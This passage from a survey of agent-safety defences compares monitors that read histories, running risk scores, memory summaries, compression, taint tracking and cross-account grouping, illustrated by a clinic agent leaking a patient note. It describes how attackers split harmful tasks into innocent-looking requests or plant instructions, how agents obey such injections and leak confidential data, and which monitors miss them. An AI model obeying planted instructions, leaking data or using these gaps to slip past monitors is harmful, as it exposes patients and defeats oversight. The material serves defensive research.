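The same thing happens in chat. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) mentions people who sought remote jobs under false identities and asked a model for cover letters and interview answers, which honest applicants also ask for.

### Reading the latest call with its history

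The most direct remedy is to give the guard model the earlier calls along with the latest one, as is done with TS-Guard. The application then has to store the whole record, and the guard model has to reread it at every step. If each of 30 steps adds 500 tokens, the guard model reads 15,000 tokens in total when it checks only the newest step, and 232,500 when it checks the full history each time.

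In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor for harmful tasks that a user has split into ordinary-looking requests. After each message, it estimates whether the conversation so far adds up to a harmful goal. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares the monitor's prompts with several alternatives on about 6,200 artificial transcripts, some with divided requests and others with planted instructions. The table gives results with Gemma 4 as the monitor and a false positive rate of at most 10%. A flag is "in time" if it comes between the agent's first commitment to anything harmful and the tool call that completes the goal.

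| What the monitor judges | Divided requests: caught / in time | Planted instructions: caught / in time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, without history | 78.4% / 33.4% | 81.5% / 62.4% |
| User and tool messages so far (a 2025 prompt) | 94.4% / 13.6% | No usable threshold |
| The intent of the whole record | 95.6% / 16.6% | No usable threshold |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole record | 94.3% / 43.3% | 99.7% / 94.9% |

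History helps if the monitor uses it to judge what the agent is doing now. The two monitors that looked for a harmful goal in the conversation could not separate injections the agent obeyed from those it resisted. Even at their strictest settings, they flagged 63% and 86% of the harmless records.

The monitor without history did surprisingly well on divided requests, which suggests that most of them contained at least one step that looked bad by itself. The clinic's three calls are harder for this monitor to detect.

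Nearly all the mistimed flags on divided requests came too early, often on preparatory steps. A safety team may welcome an early warning, so the low "in time" figures are less alarming than they look. But early flags also catch conversations that would have ended harmlessly. In most cases, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the model refused at the first harmful step. Even the 10% limit is generous, since it would allow 1,000 false alarms in 10,000 harmless conversations.

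*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a later monitor, TurnGate, that also reads the reply the model is about to give. TurnGate blocks at the earliest turn that would make the harm possible.

### Keeping a running score

A running score needs almost no storage. *SafeDream* (2026) applies a standard method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, to chat:

```
G(t) = max(0, G(t-1) + s(t) - k)
```

Here s(t) is the latest turn's risk score and k is the average score in harmless conversations. The system raises an alarm when G reaches a fixed limit. Suppose k is -4, the limit is 5, and three turns in a row score -2. Each adds 2 to G, so the third turn takes G to 6 and triggers the alarm, although each turn alone has only about a 12% probability of harm. The application stores one number per session.

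The method of combining scores matters. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proves that a weighted average can never exceed the highest single score, so four turns that each score 0.5 will never reach a threshold of 0.7. Corll's formula starts with the highest score and adds to it:

```
score = highest turn score
        + 0.45 × share of turns with any match
        + 0.15 × (number of different warning categories - 1)
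        + bonuses for rising scores or repeated messages
```

The four turns now score 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. The turn scores come from simple text patterns, so the check needs no language model. In a test, it caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%). Corll assembled most of the attacks from phrases in the categories that the patterns cover, which favours the method. The check caught no attacks in two other datasets, where the attacks used innocent wording throughout.

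A running total can only add up evidence that the individual scores already contain. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of several defences, a cumulative-sum monitor caught 12.1% of successful attacks whose individual turns looked ordinary, and flagged 15.1% of clean conversations. The clinic's three calls would each score about the same as harmless traffic, so G would stay near zero.

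### Keeping a running summary

A short written summary can preserve the facts that a number loses. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, built a system called ShadowMem that updates a summary before each tool call:

```
summary(t)  =  M(summary(t-1), latest completed step)
verdict(t)  =  J(proposed call, summary(t))
```

M and J are the same small model, Qwen3-4B, with different prompts. In one test case, an agent finds a confidential strategy document, looks up an outside contact and prepares an email with the document attached. The summary records that the document is confidential, then that the contact works elsewhere. J approves both lookups and rejects the email.

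A summary is useful only if it keeps details that turn out to matter later, so the training rewards each update to the summary for correct later verdicts as well as a correct next verdict. By default, the next verdict counts fully and each one after that counts a quarter as much as the one before it. The training also penalises summaries longer than 2,500 characters.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Extra tokens per task |
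|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | None |
| Trained judge reading the full record | 16.7% | 77.8% | 12,900 |
| ShadowMem, untrained | 0% | 0% | 7,300 |
| ShadowMem, trained | 8.3% | 94.4% | 7,000 |

The untrained version stopped every attack by blocking everything. The trained version's results are promising but come from a small test. The percentages are consistent with two successful attacks out of 24 and one failure in 18 harmless tasks. With samples that small, either true rate could be as high as about 27%. The judge that read the full record let through only two more attacks.

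Shortening the summary further loses evidence. When Wang and colleagues doubled the penalty for length, attack success rose to 20.8%. The summary also can't be used to verify claims about facts outside the record. If a user says a colleague has approved a disclosure, the clinic has to check the approval somewhere else.

### Compressing the whole record

A running summary forces M to decide what matters before the task is over. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a system that waits until the whole trajectory is available:

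1. A compressor reads the trajectory followed by 16 learned query tokens. Its internal activations at those 16 positions become the compressed record.
2. A reader receives the original trajectory with the compressed record at the end, and outputs a probability that the trajectory is unsafe.

The reader uses the compressed record as a guide but still has the text, including details that the compressor dropped. The compressor and the reader start from the same base model, and training adjusts fewer than 9 million parameters.

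Hong and colleagues compared TRACE with ordinary fine-tuning and with a version of ShadowMem that limited its summary to 512 tokens. The counts below are calculated from the published rates for one run with Qwen3-4B on ASSEBench, a set of agent records.

| | Unsafe records caught, of 150 | Safe records wrongly flagged, of 209 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87 | 11 |
| Running summary | 103 | 14 |
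| TRACE | 116 | 12 |

TRACE caught the most unsafe records, with about as many false alarms as the other two. Its advantage was much smaller on R-Judge, a benchmark of shorter records, where the Qwen3-8B version was 93.4% accurate, compared with 92.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

In a separate test, the team lengthened the context from nothing to more than 8,000 words. TRACE's safety rate, the benchmark's measure of success, fell from about 79% to 76%, while the running summary's fell from 78% to 55%. The test placed the most relevant paragraphs first, which puts a running summary at a disadvantage because later text can displace them. The gap might be smaller for records in their natural order.

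TRACE took 183 milliseconds per record, compared with 155 for the fine-tuned model, and used about twice as much memory. To check calls before they run, an application would have to compress the growing record again at each call. Hong and colleagues leave developing a version that updates step by step for future work.

In one case, an agent searched for all patients with Huntington's disease, found several doctors with the requested name and emailed the patient list to one of them. TRACE wrongly judged this safe. It also flagged a harmless request to switch off a home alarm when the owner's phone joined the Wi-Fi, apparently because of the words "disarm" and "security system".

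### Inspecting the file when it is sent

The clinic could ignore most of the history and check the third call. Before `send_file` runs, the application would open `note_17.txt` and give the classifier its contents and the recipient. This check needs the finished file and some facts about who may receive it, but no transcript. It also works if the agent wrote the file over many calls, because the finished file contains all the pieces.

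The classifier would catch a file that contained Ms Okafor's name and diagnosis, but it would probably miss the actual note, which describes tablets without identifying whose they are. The application needs a record of where the text came from.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) presents FlowSeal, which marks protected records when an agent reads them, then checks each call that writes or shares data. Calls pass if the destination is trusted and fail if it is untrusted. For other destinations, a separate model call can compare the outgoing text with the protected records, such as a proposed message with a person's diagnosis. FlowSeal can ask the agent to rewrite the message without the protected data, or ask the data's owner for consent.

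The list of trusted destinations needs care. If the clinic trusted every patient's address, the note to Mr Haddad would pass without a comparison.

### Tracking where data came from

Data-flow tracking, also called taint tracking, attaches a label to each piece of data and carries it along as the agent uses that data. A label for medical records could list who may see them:

```
readers(new text)  =  people who may read every source of that text
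```

If only Ms Okafor and Dr Lindqvist may read record 4471, the same restriction passes to the note. When the assistant tries to send the note to Mr Haddad, a fixed rule blocks the call because he isn't on the list. The rule works without interpreting the note's content, and it gives the right result in all four cases in the earlier table. The application has to store a label for every value and file, and keep each file's label with it after the session ends.

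The difficulty is working out which sources a language model used. A cautious tracker assumes anything the model writes may depend on everything it has read. If the assistant had read both patients' records, its next message could go only to people allowed to see both, perhaps just Dr Lindqvist, and it could no longer write to either patient. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this over-tainting and asks for rules on when an application can safely relax a label.

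One way to reduce it is to give the model a variable in place of the data. The assistant could then put the contents of a field into a note without reading them, and the tracker could record exactly where the text came from. This works for copying text but not for summarising it. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a system called CaMeL separates the agent's plan from the data it handles, while FIDES enforces labels for confidentiality and trustworthiness as the agent runs.

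Another system, NeuroTaint, also tries to trace data through the model's own steps. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares it with FIDES:

| Scenarios | NeuroTaint reported a flow | FIDES reported a flow |
|---|---|---|
| Data influenced an action indirectly (40) | 37 | 17 |
| Data did not reach the action (140) | 1 | 94 |
| Several sources on the same topic, no real flow (14) | 14 | 9 |

NeuroTaint did far better on the first two groups but raised a false alarm in every case in the third. These false alarms would matter at a clinic, where many records discuss the same illnesses and medicines. However, a reported flow does not have to be blocked, because another check can decide whether the recipient may have the data.

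### Work spread over sessions and accounts

All these methods depend on the application having the relevant history. TRACE's tests capped records at 32,000 tokens, and any history beyond a guard model's limit has to be dropped or summarised. A new session can also begin with an empty history and a running score of zero.

A large provider can look for connections between sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this in four steps:

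1. A standard monitor scores each request.
2. The system converts the request to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to a group of similar requests from all accounts.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious records.
4. If a request looks suspicious, or its group has collected enough evidence, a second model reads the related records together.

The second model runs rarely, so about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay. The table gives results on simulated cybersecurity attacks. An attack counts as caught if the monitor blocks any part of it.

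| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.5% |

The improvement is real but moderate. A false positive rate of 1.5% would mean about 400 refusals in 27,200 harmless conversations, and attacks are probably much rarer than one in 100 in ordinary traffic.

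No monitor can observe what people do with answers outside the service. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that the provider's records can be identical whether or not someone later combines the answers, so better analysis of those records can't distinguish the two cases. The provider would need other evidence, such as reliable links between accounts, or some control over how people use the answers. The clinic is better placed when its own email tool performs the harmful step, because it can inspect every file before the tool sends it.

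### Effort and privacy

Dividing a task takes extra work, and the pieces may not fit together well. Brown and colleagues found that a strong model working alone solved 44% of 12 difficult security exercises. When a weaker model divided the work in advance and gave the pieces to the strong one, the rate fell to 28%. But it rose to 64% when the weaker model could adjust the division as results came in, so defenders can't rely on division to make an attack less effective. Repeated attempts also leave more evidence. The monitor caught some ordinary jailbreaks too, because attackers reused similar versions in different sessions.

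Collecting that evidence reduces everyone else's privacy. Pramod and colleagues describe monitoring as surveillance of users and warn that false alarms can send harmless conversations to human reviewers. A monitor that groups requests across accounts has to store text from many people who have done nothing wrong. Sun and colleagues note that stronger identity checks reduce both access and privacy. At the clinic, a full history of tool calls would duplicate patients' medical records.

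The defences differ in how much patient information they expose. A running score reveals little about a patient, while a written summary may contain a name and a diagnosis. A data-flow label can be a record number and a list of permitted readers. The clinic could keep that label as long as `note_17.txt` exists and delete the conversation much sooner, but it would then have less to examine if Mr Haddad reported the mistake months later.
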